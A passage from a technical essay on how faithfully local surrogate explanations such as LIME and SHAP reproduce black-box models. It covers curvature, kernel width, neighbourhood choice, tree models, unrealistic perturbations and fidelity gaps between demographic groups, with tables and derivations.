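| 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.045 | 0.068 | 0.038 | 0.048 |
| 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.009 |

The typical error is largest at about 0.79, where the curve bends most. R² is lowest at 0.98, even though the typical error there is less than half as large, because the output hardly varies among applicants who are nearly certain of approval. The three applicants therefore get explanations of different quality, even though the model uses every feature in the same way for everyone.

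The formulas reproduce the pattern but get some of the numbers wrong. At 0.5 the second derivative is zero, so the formula gives no error, and the actual error of 0.026 comes from higher-order terms. At 0.98 the close match in R² is partly luck, because the formula understates both residual and total variance by a little more than half. The approximation improves as the neighbourhood shrinks. When the standard deviation is halved, the actual R² at 0.79 is 0.968 and the formula gives 0.960.

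The higher-order terms also affect the coefficients. When perturbations are normally distributed, each coefficient of the best linear fit, without sampling error, equals the black box's slope averaged over the neighbourhood. At a probability of 0.5, the slope is 0.25 and the average slope is 0.21. At 0.98, the slope is 0.020 and the average is 0.029, so the explanation overstates the effect of a very small change by almost half. *GLIME* (2023) generalises LIME's sampling in a framework that includes SmoothGrad, which computes this average slope directly.

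The formulas fail for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network computes a function made of linear pieces that meet at boundaries. Its Hessian is zero everywhere except at those boundaries, so the formula would give a perfect R² even when a dozen of them cross the neighbourhood. The only safe way to find the error there is to measure it on sampled points.

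### What an explanation can rule out

The calculation above requires knowing how curved the black box is, which the person who receives an explanation usually doesn't know. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what that person can conclude. They start with a class of functions that might include the black box. The prediction $f(x_0)$ rules out every function with a different value at $x_0$, and the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if, with positive probability, a random sample of other inputs has some pattern of outputs that the prediction alone allows but the explanation excludes.

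Günther and colleagues prove that a black box's gradient at $x_0$ is uninformative if the recipient knows only that the black box is differentiable. Suppose some differentiable function has the right value at $x_0$ and gives a thousand other applicants any particular outputs. Almost surely, none of these applicants is exactly at $x_0$, so some ball around $x_0$ contains none of them. We can change the function only inside that ball, keeping it differentiable and its value at $x_0$ the same, so that it has the reported gradient there. The new function fits the explanation and still gives the thousand applicants the same outputs, so the explanation doesn't rule out any such outputs.

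Limiting a function's steepness doesn't make linear surrogates reliable, because a gentle slope can still reverse direction over a tiny distance. Adding more explanations doesn't help either, because the same problem can arise with any finite number of them. Even a function that stays very close to a straight line can have any gradient at a given point if it has tiny ripples.

The gradient becomes informative when there is also a limit on how fast it can change. Suppose the gradient can change by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. At a distance $d$ from $x_0$, the black box's output is then within $\tfrac12\beta d^2$ of the straight-line prediction. For example, suppose an applicant's score is 0.80, slopes never exceed 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.2. For a similar applicant at a distance of 0.5, the first applicant's score and the slope limit put the output between 0.6 and 1.0. With the gradient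 as well, the output must be within 0.025 of the straight-line prediction.

If $\beta$ were 200, the gradient would narrow the same range by well under 0.01 and would still count as informative. Günther and colleagues present informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, and leave open how much information an explanation carries. They also show that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for trees with a depth limit of $K$, but the proof for depth-limited trees uses samples of more than $2^K$ points. Representing the sum of a hundred trees of depth 6 as a single tree can require a depth of 600, and the proof would then use more than $2^{600}$ applicants, which is more than any dataset could contain.

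Günther and colleagues believe their results support the conjecture that a function has useful local explanations at every point only if it is already simple. The case for extending their theorems to the models that lenders and hospitals train seems much weaker than the theorems themselves.

One limitation of the negative results is that their definition of an informative explanation requires certainty. An anchor is an explanation that gives a box of inputs and the share of them that get the same decision as $x_0$. Günther and colleagues prove that anchors are uninformative for trees of unlimited depth unless that share is exactly 100%. But someone who learns that 95% of applicants in a box are approved has learned a lot about the next applicant from that box. A surrogate reported with its fidelity is informative in much the same way. If its root-mean-square error is 0.05, then for any black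 box, at most one in sixteen of the inputs in the evaluation distribution can have an error above 0.2. Günther and colleagues mention high-probability versions of their framework as future work, and I expect the negative results to be considerably weaker there.

The other reason is that the proof requires a ripple exactly where the explained applicant is, and nothing in ordinary training would put one there. The worry would be real if a trained model had ripples everywhere, but the theorems do not address whether trained models do. Also, a surrogate fitted over a neighbourhood averages the slopes, so a ripple much narrower than the neighbourhood would barely change its coefficients.

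Still, the theorems show that someone who gets a list of coefficients needs to know how far from $x_0$ they hold. Günther and colleagues also show that an explanation is informative if the gradient is stable around the explained input, even without a guarantee about the whole model. The same model can therefore give one person an informative explanation and another an uninformative one.

### Curvature in trained models

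In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of trained image classifiers' decision boundaries in pixel space. A flat boundary has zero curvature, and a circle of radius $\rho$ has curvature $1/\rho$. In many dimensions, a boundary has a separate curvature $\kappa_i$ for each principal direction.

These curvatures put a ceiling on the R² of a linear surrogate. Dividing the Hessian by the length of the gradient, and keeping only the directions that run along the boundary, gives a table with the $\kappa_i$ as its eigenvalues. For an explained input on the boundary, to the same order of approximation as before,

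$$R^2 \le \frac{1}{1 + \tfrac12\sigma^2\sum_i \kappa_i^2}.$$

If the boundary is a circle whose radius equals $\sigma$, R² is at most about 0.67. Switching from probabilities to log-odds does not raise this limit, because the boundary does not move. But a flat boundary does not guarantee a good fit. R² in the table above fell to 0.69 for logistic regression, whose boundary is flat.

Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected boundary curvature much more than the architecture or the accuracy on test images did. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small alterations designed to fool it, made the boundaries flatter. Every boundary point they examined curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others, the pattern that lets errors cancel at the centre of a neighbourhood. The boundaries also curved much less along random directions than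 along the directions in which they were closest to the image. LIME perturbs at random, so it would mostly sample directions with less curvature, which is some reason to think that worst-case results understate average fidelity. However, the evidence comes from small colour photographs, and curvature may be quite different for a lender's table of incomes and debts.

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* gives the most direct evidence that linear surrogates do worse on more complicated networks. It tested linear LIME on networks with increasing numbers of hidden layers, trained on five data sets. With three or more hidden layers, R² often fell below 0.2, which the paper attributes to highly nonlinear boundaries. Deeper networks may well be more nonlinear, but they may also give more predictions close to 0 or 1, where R² falls because the output is nearly flat. *An End-to-End Explainable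 AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), an applied study of energy systems, likewise attributes LIME's poor fit on a neural network to a very nonlinear relationship between building type and energy use.

Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, give the example of two patients who have similar cholesterol and sodium levels and get the same prediction. Because the decision boundary wiggles between them, cholesterol is the top feature for one and sodium for the other. Their method, GPEC, estimates how uncertain an explanation is. It treats two inputs as less similar when the boundary near them is more convoluted, and they prove that bending a boundary made of flat pieces always lowers this similarity.

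Hill and colleagues then trained boosted trees with increasing penalties on the number of leaves, which should simplify the decision boundary. As the penalty rose from zero to its strongest setting, GPEC's average uncertainty fell from 1.57 to 1.16 on census data and from 2.67 to 0.25 on German credit data. This is weaker evidence about surrogate fidelity than it appears, because they designed GPEC to respond to boundary complexity, and it does not measure how closely a surrogate matches the black box.

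In the same experiment, Hill and colleagues also tested BayesLIME, a Bayesian version of LIME's linear model that was not designed to detect complicated boundaries. Its uncertainty grows with the scatter of the black box's outputs around the linear fit. With penalties used to simplify the black box, BayesLIME's average uncertainty fell from 0.085 to 0.045 on the German credit data but only from 0.097 to 0.095 on the census data. On handwritten digits, where the penalty applied to a neural network's weights, it fell from 2.45 to 0.74. These results are roughly consistent with simpler models being easier to fit in some cases but not in others, though penalties also shrink the variation in the outputs, which would reduce the scatter by itself.

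Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, tested LIME, SHAP and a third method on 32 data sets and found that explanation quality did not consistently follow the models' predictive performance. The data set's complexity and feature distribution seemed to matter more. Their faithfulness tests alter features and check whether the output responds as the explanation implies, so the result concerns the features an explanation names more than how well a surrogate fits the model across a neighbourhood.

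Explaining a smoothed copy of the model can make the explanations smoother without changing the model itself. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) finds that, for ReLU networks, this makes the explanation simpler but less faithful to the original network, and proposes an "explanation gap" to measure the difference. Smoothing the black box itself avoids that gap but changes the model the lender uses.

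How hard a boundary is to approximate also depends on where people are in relation to it. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) studies how to approximate a whole classifier with a simple decision tree in which each split is a straight cut. In one example, the classifier accepts everything inside a circle. If people crowd ever closer to the circle on both sides, Bressan and colleagues expect the tree to need more and more cuts to reach a given accuracy. If the same classifier is applied to a population with an empty ring just outside the circle, the outline of a polygon fits within the ring, and a tree of fixed depth classifies everyone correctly.

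## How the choice of neighbourhood decides where the surrogate is right

Anyone who fits a local surrogate has to choose which inputs it should match. Least squares then keeps the error small where those inputs are dense and heavily weighted, but the error can be large elsewhere. Depending on this choice, a surrogate for the same applicant and black box can be accurate close to the applicant, or accurate for the population as a whole but poor for the applicant.

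### Kernels that are too wide or too narrow

In LIME, the kernel width largely determines the neighbourhood. *Explaining the Explainer* describes the trade-off in setting it. If the width is very large, every perturbed input counts about equally, so the linear model has to summarise the whole black box and fails if the black box is complicated. With a very small width, only inputs almost identical to the explained one carry any weight. Those inputs are identical after binning, so the fitted model is a constant.

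LIME's default kernel width for tabular data, 0.75√d for d features, is fairly wide. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* notes that it is already above 1 with two features and concludes that it is not truly local. Garreau and von Luxburg nevertheless consider it satisfactory, because narrow kernels have worse problems. As the width shrinks to zero, so do the surrogate's coefficients, and some change sign on the way. With their example model, trained on wine data, a user could conclude at one width that a feature raises the prediction and at another that it lowers it.

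Some of these effects come from the bins, not from curvature. *Explaining the Explainer* tests a simplified LIME on the black box 10x₁ − 10x₂, in which both features matter equally. At a width of 1 the coefficients are about 11.4 and −4.1, and at 0.53 the second one vanishes. Garreau and von Luxburg later showed that the package's default weights prevent this for linear models, but that changing the number of bins can also make coefficients vanish. With data spread evenly from −10 to 10 and an input near the middle, going from four bins to five brings every coefficient for a linear model close to zero. The input now falls in the central bin, whose average equals the average of all the other bins, so the difference between them is zero.

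For images, *GLIME* shows how a narrow kernel gives most samples negligible weight. Suppose an image has 20 patches, the kernel width is 0.25 (LIME's default for images), and distance is the number of deleted patches. LIME deletes each patch with probability one half. An image with half its patches missing gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and even an image with one patch missing gets only 10⁻⁷. Just one sample in 50,000 has at most one patch missing. With weights this small, the ridge penalty, which is harmless at ordinary widths, dominates the fit and pushes the coefficients towards zero. In one case, two runs with 16,384 samples each and different random seeds gave explanations that overlapped by less than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

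*GLIME* builds the weights into the sampling by keeping each patch with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)). It converges to the same explanation as LIME with far fewer samples. At a kernel width σ of 1, this probability is 0.73. At 0.25, the sampler would almost never delete a patch, so a kernel that narrow remains uninformative. *GLIME* also allows continuous noise around the input, which does not have this limitation.

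Gaudel and colleagues found the same degeneration on tables, where they switched off the bins. For a random forest trained on wine data, LIME returned nothing but zeros at a width of 0.1, and going from 0.75 to 100 reordered the features. Their method, s-LIME, draws continuous perturbations whose spread is σ and weights them all equally. As σ shrinks, the coefficients approach the black box's gradient. These are the average R² scores on two of their data sets, one about diabetes and one about criminal defendants (Compas):

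| Data set | Black box | s-LIME | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Neural network | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Compas | Neural network | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Diabetes | Random forest | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Compas | Random forest | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Gaudel and colleagues picked the width that gave each method its best average R². A small neighbourhood is easier to fit, so some of the gain may come from an easier test. Another result avoids this problem. For a logistic regression on the Compas data, where the features that matter are known, s-LIME recovered all of them and LIME recovered 52%. The next example shows why the random forests gained little.

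Researchers disagree about how R² changes with kernel width. *OptiLIME* (2020) found that as the kernel widens, R² falls steadily and explanations become more stable between runs, and it proposes choosing the width that best balances R² and stability. Gaudel and colleagues found no such pattern. *OptiLIME*'s demonstration used a single feature, so plenty of samples landed close to the explained input, and a narrow kernel harms the fit less in that case.

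There may be no single best width even for one model. Gaudel and colleagues explained a deep network's classifications of three stars from their brightness over time, and R² peaked at a different width for each star (0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02). For a logistic regression on the same data, the same widths were best for every star. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) gives an example in which one class occupies a strip between two regions of the other. Deep inside a region, widths of 1 and 2 give the same coefficients, but near the edge of the strip they give very different ones. So explanations depend most on the width for people close to the point where the model's decision changes.

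*Regional Explanations* (2026) found that slightly changing the neighbourhood width could greatly alter LIME's coefficients for a random forest on German credit data. It points out that nobody knows the true local importance in real applications, so there is no reference for tuning the width. *Green LIME* (2025) also describes the choice of width as unsettled.

### One step, many slopes

Decision trees and their ensembles have outputs that are flat almost everywhere and jump at thresholds. The simplest such black box has one feature, x, and returns 1 if x is above 0 and 0 otherwise. Suppose we explain it at x₀ by adding normally distributed noise δ with standard deviation σ and fitting a line by ordinary least squares, without bins or weights.

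The slope of the best line is the covariance of the output with δ, divided by the variance of δ. Only draws that land above the step contribute to the covariance, since the output is 0 for the rest:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f,\delta) = \int_{-x_0}^{\infty} \delta\,\frac{1}{\sigma}\varphi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)d\delta = \sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{x_0}{\sigma}\right),$$

where φ is the standard normal density. Dividing by σ² gives

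$$\text{slope} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{x_0}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is the density of perturbed inputs at the step. As with smooth models, it is the average slope over the neighbourhood, a rule that Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, derive from a result called Stein's lemma. Here all of the slope is concentrated at one point. For an input one unit above the step:

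| σ | Inputs that cross the step | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.0005 | 0.0006 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.10 | 0.62 |

The slope is greatest when σ equals the distance to the step, and falls towards zero on either side. With σ = 0.25, most runs of 5,000 samples would contain no input that crosses the step, so their surrogates would show the feature having no effect. R² keeps rising with σ towards a limit of 2/π, about 0.64. For a smooth black box, R² usually falls as σ grows, because the function looks less straight over a wider neighbourhood. Choosing the width by R², which worked well for Gaudel and colleagues, would therefore select the widest neighbourhood available here.

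None of these slopes is the true importance of x. A small change in x has no effect on the output, but a drop of more than one unit changes it completely. The value of σ determines how much each of these facts affects the slope.

With two features, σ can also decide which one ranks first. Suppose a score rises by 0.1 at a debt threshold half a standard deviation from the applicant, and by 0.4 at an income threshold two standard deviations away. At σ = 0.5, the coefficients per standard deviation are 0.048 for debt and 0.0001 for income. At σ = 2, they are 0.019 and 0.048. The applicant would be told that the decision depends on debt in the first case and mostly on income in the second, though each explanation is the best linear fit to the same model at its σ.

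A forest adds up hundreds of trees, so its prediction jumps at many thresholds. The surrogate's coefficient for a feature combines these jumps, weighting each by how many perturbed inputs fall near it. Gaudel and colleagues note that s-LIME returns zeros for such models once σ is small enough. They suggest using a larger σ or a surrogate made of rules.

LIME's default procedure has a further problem with trees, because it measures distance by counting the features on which two points fall in different bins. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a tree on a function of two features that was flat except for one bump. When an input was far from the bump but shared its bin on one feature, LIME gave that feature a large coefficient, even though the tree's output was constant around the input. Garreau and von Luxburg expect this to matter less with many features, since such matches are rarer.

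### Sampling around the boundary

Laugel and colleagues showed early on that LIME's fidelity depends on the location of the input being explained. They trained a random forest on 1,000 points from half-moons, a standard toy data set of two interlocking crescents, and drew the straight boundary implied by LIME's surrogate at each of three points. The three lines had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each point. At one point, the line sloped up where the nearby boundary sloped down.

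Laugel and colleagues then measured LIME's fidelity around every test point, using the AUROC on inputs drawn uniformly from a ball around the point, and coloured a map of the crescents by the score. Fidelity was poor where the local boundary differed from the overall trend. For the three points, it was also worse in small balls than in large ones. They concluded that globally influential features were masking features that mattered only locally.

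To fix this, their algorithm grows a sphere around the explained input until it finds an input that gets the other decision. It then draws training points evenly from a ball around that second input, rather than around the explained one, and fits the surrogate to the black box's decisions at those points. The comparison below includes a version of LIME with a narrower kernel, tuned for each data set. The scores are AUROCs in a ball whose radius is 5% of the distance from the explained input to the furthest data point.

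| Data set | LIME, default width | LIME, reduced width | Sampling at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Narrowing the kernel barely improved fidelity, and slightly reduced it on the tennis data. Moving the sample improved fidelity on every dataset. On the credit data, it also made fidelity more even across people, cutting the standard deviation from 0.21 to 0.12.

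The AUROC is undefined when a ball contains only one class, as will often happen for people far from the boundary, so we can probably learn little about these people from the averages. The averages also measure how well a surrogate separates the two classes, which the new method trains it to do, and not how well it reproduces the probabilities.

More recently, *ExpProof* (2025) tested BorderLIME, a boundary-centred variant of LIME, on neural networks and found it consistently more faithful than standard LIME. Another recent method, *ABLE*, generates pairs of inputs on opposite sides of the nearby boundary, so that the surrogate is always fitted to both classes.

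Whether the boundary is the right place to sample depends on what the person wants to know. Someone refused a loan may want to know what separates them from approval, and a surrogate fitted at the nearest point of approval is a reasonable way to find out. But if that point is far from the applicant, the surrogate describes how the black box treats people with quite different finances, and it may be wrong about how a small raise would change this applicant's score.

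### An average made mostly of distant points

Burger measured how much variation is lost in a neighbourhood's average. The first of three experiments again used the half-moons data, with a neural network as the black box. Burger picked 50 inputs to which the network gave a probability between 0.49 and 0.51, and perturbed each with normal noise of standard deviation 1. For each input, Burger fitted a logistic surrogate, whose output is always a valid probability, to 3,000 perturbed points and scored it on 4,500 new ones.

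| Distance from the explained input | Share of scoring points | Squared error | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.58 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.74 |

The surrogate's typical error is 0.33 close to the explained input and 0.23 overall. Near the input it is not much better than a constant, although its overall skill of 0.74 looks fairly good. At the explained inputs, its probability was off by 0.19 on average. Fitting the surrogate to the network's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions made almost no difference.

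The 4.3% follows from the geometry. With two features, the share of standard normal noise that lands within a distance r is 1 − exp(−r²/2), or 4.4% for r = 0.3. With ten features, the share within the same distance is below two in a billion, and the typical distance is about 3.2 standard deviations. Noise centred on the applicant therefore contains almost no points similar to the applicant unless σ is small.

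Burger's setup is a hard case because the crescents are only about three units across, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 covers much of the data, and because every explained input was on the boundary. A narrower neighbourhood would probably have shrunk the difference, and inputs in flat regions might not have shown it at all. But a large error on the boundary is a serious problem, because decisions about people there could easily have gone the other way.

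### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

If a surrogate can be good in one region and bad in another, one might hope for an explanation that is good in every neighbourhood. Han and colleagues prove that for most black boxes there is none. Let ℓ(f, g, x) be the disagreement between the black box f and a surrogate g at the input x, and let G be the family of allowed surrogates. Define

$$d(f,G) = \min_{g\in G}\,\max_{x}\,\ell(f,g,x),$$

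the smallest worst-case disagreement that any member of G can achieve over the whole input space. It is zero if f itself belongs to G, and large if f is far more complicated than anything in G.

The theorem states that if a surrogate g* disagrees with f by at most ε throughout some neighbourhood of x₀, there is another neighbourhood of x₀ in which the disagreement reaches at least d(f, G).

To prove this, let x_adv be the input where g* disagrees with f the most. Let the second neighbourhood be the straight line from x₀ to x_adv, sampled evenly. This line includes x_adv, so the largest disagreement on it is the maximum over all inputs. Since d(f, G) is the smallest such maximum that any surrogate can have, the largest disagreement between g* and f on the line is at least d(f, G).

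The theorem's second neighbourhood extends to the input where the surrogate's error is largest, wherever that is. For example, let f(x) = x² for x between −10 and 10, with straight lines as surrogates and the absolute difference as the disagreement. The best single line is the constant 50, which is off by 50 at worst, so d(f, G) = 50. If the tangent at x = 1, which is 2x − 1, is used to explain f there, its error is (x − 1)². Within 0.1 of x = 1, the error is at most 0.01. The largest error is 121, at x = −10, so the second neighbourhood is the segment from 1 to −10, even though hardly anyone who asks about x = 1 wants an explanation that holds at −10.

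The proof never uses ε, so the theorem applies to both excellent and terrible local fits. The theorem also bounds only the worst disagreement in the second neighbourhood. In the example, the average disagreement there is about 40, which is below d(f, G). The theorem is compatible with a surrogate that is accurate in every neighbourhood a user would care about, so it is not evidence that local surrogates are useless. It does imply Han and colleagues' practical conclusion that it is futile to look for the best explanation without saying which neighbourhood it is for.

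Their experiment supports that conclusion better than the theorem does, because it compares two neighbourhoods that people use in practice. They explained 100 predictions of a neural network that estimates life expectancy from data about countries. They scored each explanation by altering the features it ranked lowest, much as the prediction gap test does. When they replaced those features with zero, LIME and SHAP did best, but when they added Gaussian noise, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did. A benchmark that uses only one kind of perturbation will therefore favour the methods that use the same kind.

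### Perturbed inputs that nobody could have

Choosing a neighbourhood also means deciding whether it may contain inputs describing people who could not exist. Burger separates impossible inputs, such as a negative number of working hours, from inputs that merely combine features in unusual ways. The second experiment measured both.

To study unusual inputs, Burger used two features with a correlation of 0.95 and set a density cutoff that about 10% of genuine points fall below. The table shows the share of perturbed inputs that fall below the cutoff when the noise ignores the correlation and when it preserves it.

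| Size of the noise | Independent noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 38.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.0 | 66.8% | 17.7% |

Real breast tumour measurements gave similar results when perturbed tumours were counted as unusual if their distance from real cases exceeded a cutoff. For radius and perimeter, which are almost perfectly correlated, independent noise made 66% of the perturbed tumours unusual, compared with 12% for correlated noise. Both rates were about 7% for radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated.

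Preserving the correlations did not reduce the share of impossible inputs. On five numerical features from the Adult data set, a collection of American census records, 72.9% of inputs with independent noise and 73.2% with correlated noise broke a physical constraint. Most of these had a negative capital gain or loss. This is because, when a person has neither gains nor losses, symmetric noise makes each value negative half the time, so at least one is negative in 75% of draws. Resampling from the 150 most similar real records produced no impossible inputs.

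LIME's own sampler produced far fewer impossible inputs, only 0.2%, on a different set of six features. That set left out capital gains and losses, so the low rate is probably due more to the choice of features than to the sampler. About 4.5% of the inputs still fell outside the survey's scope, for example because the person was too young.

The third experiment partly answers whether unrealistic inputs make a surrogate less faithful. Burger explained a random forest's predictions for 250 people in the Adult data, changed only how the perturbed inputs were generated, and scored each surrogate on the 50 most similar people in held-out data. To make the "shuffled" inputs, Burger took the similar real records and permuted each column separately, which breaks the links between features.

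| Source of perturbed inputs | Squared error | Error at the explained input | Top feature differs from first row | Inputs flagged as unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar real records | 0.0064 | 0.043 | – | 4.2% |
| The same, drawn again | 0.0064 | 0.044 | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| The same, shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 20.4% | 4.8% |
| LIME's own sampler | 0.0172 | 0.089 | 90.0% | 35.9% |

Shuffling changed the most important feature for a fifth of the people but left the squared error almost unchanged. Some of these changes are sampling noise, since drawing the records again changed the top feature for 8%. The rest show that quite different coefficients can reproduce the forest's predictions about equally well. A good fidelity score therefore does not determine which feature an applicant should hear about first.

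These results do not show that unrealistic inputs are harmless. The shuffled records came from similar people, so shuffling created few strange combinations, and the detector flagged hardly more records than before shuffling. LIME's sampler produced far more unusual inputs and 2.7 times the squared error. However, it also drew from the whole population, while the surrogates were scored on similar people, which favours surrogates fitted to local records. Burger does not attribute the difference to any single cause.

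Whether unrealistic inputs are a fault depends on what the explanation is meant to describe. They are a fault if a lender uses the explanation to tell an applicant how the model treats people in similar circumstances. The black box's training data included nobody like these perturbed inputs, so its outputs for them are extrapolations, and fitting the surrogate to those outputs makes it less accurate for real people.

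Unusual inputs may be the only way to find out which features the black box uses, as in the earlier example of rent and income rising together. A security tester also needs strange inputs to learn how the model handles strange applications, and impossible ones if the system might receive data with errors. Burger advises stating which population an explanation is about, and not replacing the plausible population with an unconstrained one without saying so.

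One way to restrict the neighbourhood to plausible inputs is to learn what realistic data look like, but Dhurandhar, Ramamurthy and colleagues point out in *Locally Invariant Explanations* that this is typically resource-intensive and sometimes impossible. Resampling real records takes fewer resources but requires access to enough records near the person in question.

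## What a fidelity gap between groups is

A fidelity gap is a difference in average fidelity between two groups of people. To measure one, an auditor scores the explanation of each person's prediction, averages the scores within each group and compares the averages. The score can be any of the fidelity measures described earlier, and the choice affects the result. For example, Balagopalan and colleagues score local surrogates only at the explained input, so they measure gaps in point agreement. SHAP matches the black box exactly at that input when it keeps all the features, so it has no gap by this measure, even if it describes similar inputs badly.

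### Two definitions

Let $s_i$ be the fidelity score for person $i$, such as 1 if the surrogate and the black box choose the same class and 0 if they don't. Let $\bar s$ be the average over everyone and $\bar s_j$ the average over group $j$. Balagopalan and colleagues define the worst-group shortfall, which they call the maximum fidelity gap from average, as

$$\Delta = \max_j\,(\bar s - \bar s_j).$$

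This is the amount by which the overall average overstates fidelity for the worst-served group. Their other measure, the mean pairwise gap, averages the absolute difference over every pair of the $G$ groups:

$$\Delta^{\text{group}} = \frac{2}{G(G-1)} \sum_{j<k} |\bar s_j - \bar s_k|.$$

With two groups there is only one pair, so this is just the fidelity gap. The shortfall then follows from the gap and the sizes of the groups. Let $q$ be the better-served group's share of the data, and call its average $\bar s_a$ and the other group's $\bar s_b$. The overall average is $q\bar s_a + (1-q)\bar s_b$, and subtracting $\bar s_b$ gives

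$$\Delta = q\,(\bar s_a - \bar s_b).$$

Suppose surrogates agree with a lender's model for 95% of men and 85% of women, a gap of 10 points. If 80% of applicants are men, overall agreement is 93%, and women's shortfall from that average is 8 points. If 80% are women, overall agreement is 87% and the shortfall is only 2 points. It shrinks because women now make up most of the average, even though each woman's explanation is just as likely to be wrong as before.

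In one of Balagopalan and colleagues' results on census data, the fidelity gap between the sexes is 20.6 points and the shortfall is 6.9, which implies that the sex with lower fidelity made up about two thirds of the people tested. Anyone comparing shortfalls across data sets therefore also needs the group sizes.

The mean pairwise gap can also understate how badly one group is served when there are many groups. If one group out of $G$ has fidelity $d$ below all the others, which are equal, only $G-1$ of the pairs differ in fidelity, and the mean pairwise gap is $2d/G$. With five groups it is $0.4d$. Dividing the well-served people into more groups would lower it further without changing anyone's explanation. The shortfall would stay the same, at $0.98d$ if the badly served group is 2% of the data.

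Small changes in how a measure is worded can also change its value. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024), which reuses both measures, describes the shortfall as a deviation from "the average fidelity across all groups". Balagopalan and colleagues' formula averages over people. If it gave each group equal weight instead, the shortfall for two groups would always be half the gap.

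The formulas also assume that a higher score is better. If $s_i$ is an error, the shortfall formula picks out the best-served group unless the sign is reversed. The identity for two groups fails for AUROC because AUROC is not an average over people. A surrogate might rank people perfectly within each group but score everyone in one group too high. Each group's AUROC would then be 1 and the overall AUROC would be lower, so the shortfall would be negative.

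### Fair models, truthful explanations and equal fidelity

A fidelity gap directly concerns only whether a black box's explanations are equally faithful for every group. Whether the black box treats groups fairly and whether its explanations show this truthfully are separate questions, though people often confuse the three. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) distinguishes using explanations to study a model's fairness from asking that the explanations themselves be fair. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, likewise treats unequal fidelity and explanations that conceal an unfair model as separate problems, and notes that fidelity can be unequal even when the predictions are fair.

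Dai and colleagues illustrate unequal fidelity with a hypothetical diagnostic model that relies on irrelevant features, such as the hospital's name, for both men and women. The explanations for men reveal this, so doctors learn to distrust the model's predictions for men. The explanations for women wrongly show the model relying on fever and heart rate, so doctors keep trusting its predictions for women and misdiagnose more of them. The harm to women comes from the explanations, because the model has the same flaw for both sexes.

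A faithful explanation can also mislead people about a model's fairness. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, trained a model to predict high incomes from census data, then retrained it to suppress the influence of sex. Sex no longer affected the output, and its importance in the explanations correctly fell to zero. But the retrained model made the same prediction as the original for more than 98% of the test cases, and the difference in average output between the sexes fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The model had switched to marital status and family relationship, which carry much of the same information, so the zero importance of sex was not evidence of equal treatment.

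### The parity theorem

Demographic parity is a fairness criterion that requires a model's average output, or its approval rate, to be the same for every group. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021), in *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?*, say that an explanation preserves fairness if replacing the black box with the surrogate leaves a fairness measure such as demographic parity nearly unchanged. Balagopalan and colleagues prove a theorem that connects fairness preservation to fidelity.

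Let $f$ be the black box and $g_i$ the surrogate for person $i$, and define the residual as $\varepsilon_i = g_i(x_i) - f(x_i)$. Let $P_f$ be the black box's parity gap, meaning its average output in group 1 minus its average output in group 0, and let $P_g$ be the same difference for the surrogates. Then

$$P_g - P_f = \bar\varepsilon_1 - \bar\varepsilon_0,$$

where $\bar\varepsilon_1$ and $\bar\varepsilon_0$ are the groups' mean residuals. To prove it, write each surrogate output as $f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$ and average within each group. The surrogates' average in group 1 is the black box's average plus $\bar\varepsilon_1$, and in group 0 it is the black box's average plus $\bar\varepsilon_0$. Subtracting one from the other gives the result.

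The proof assumes nothing about how well the surrogates fit, so the theorem holds for terrible surrogates as well as good ones. The residuals are signed, however, and can cancel. Here are four invented applicants:

| Applicant | Group | Black box | Surrogate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

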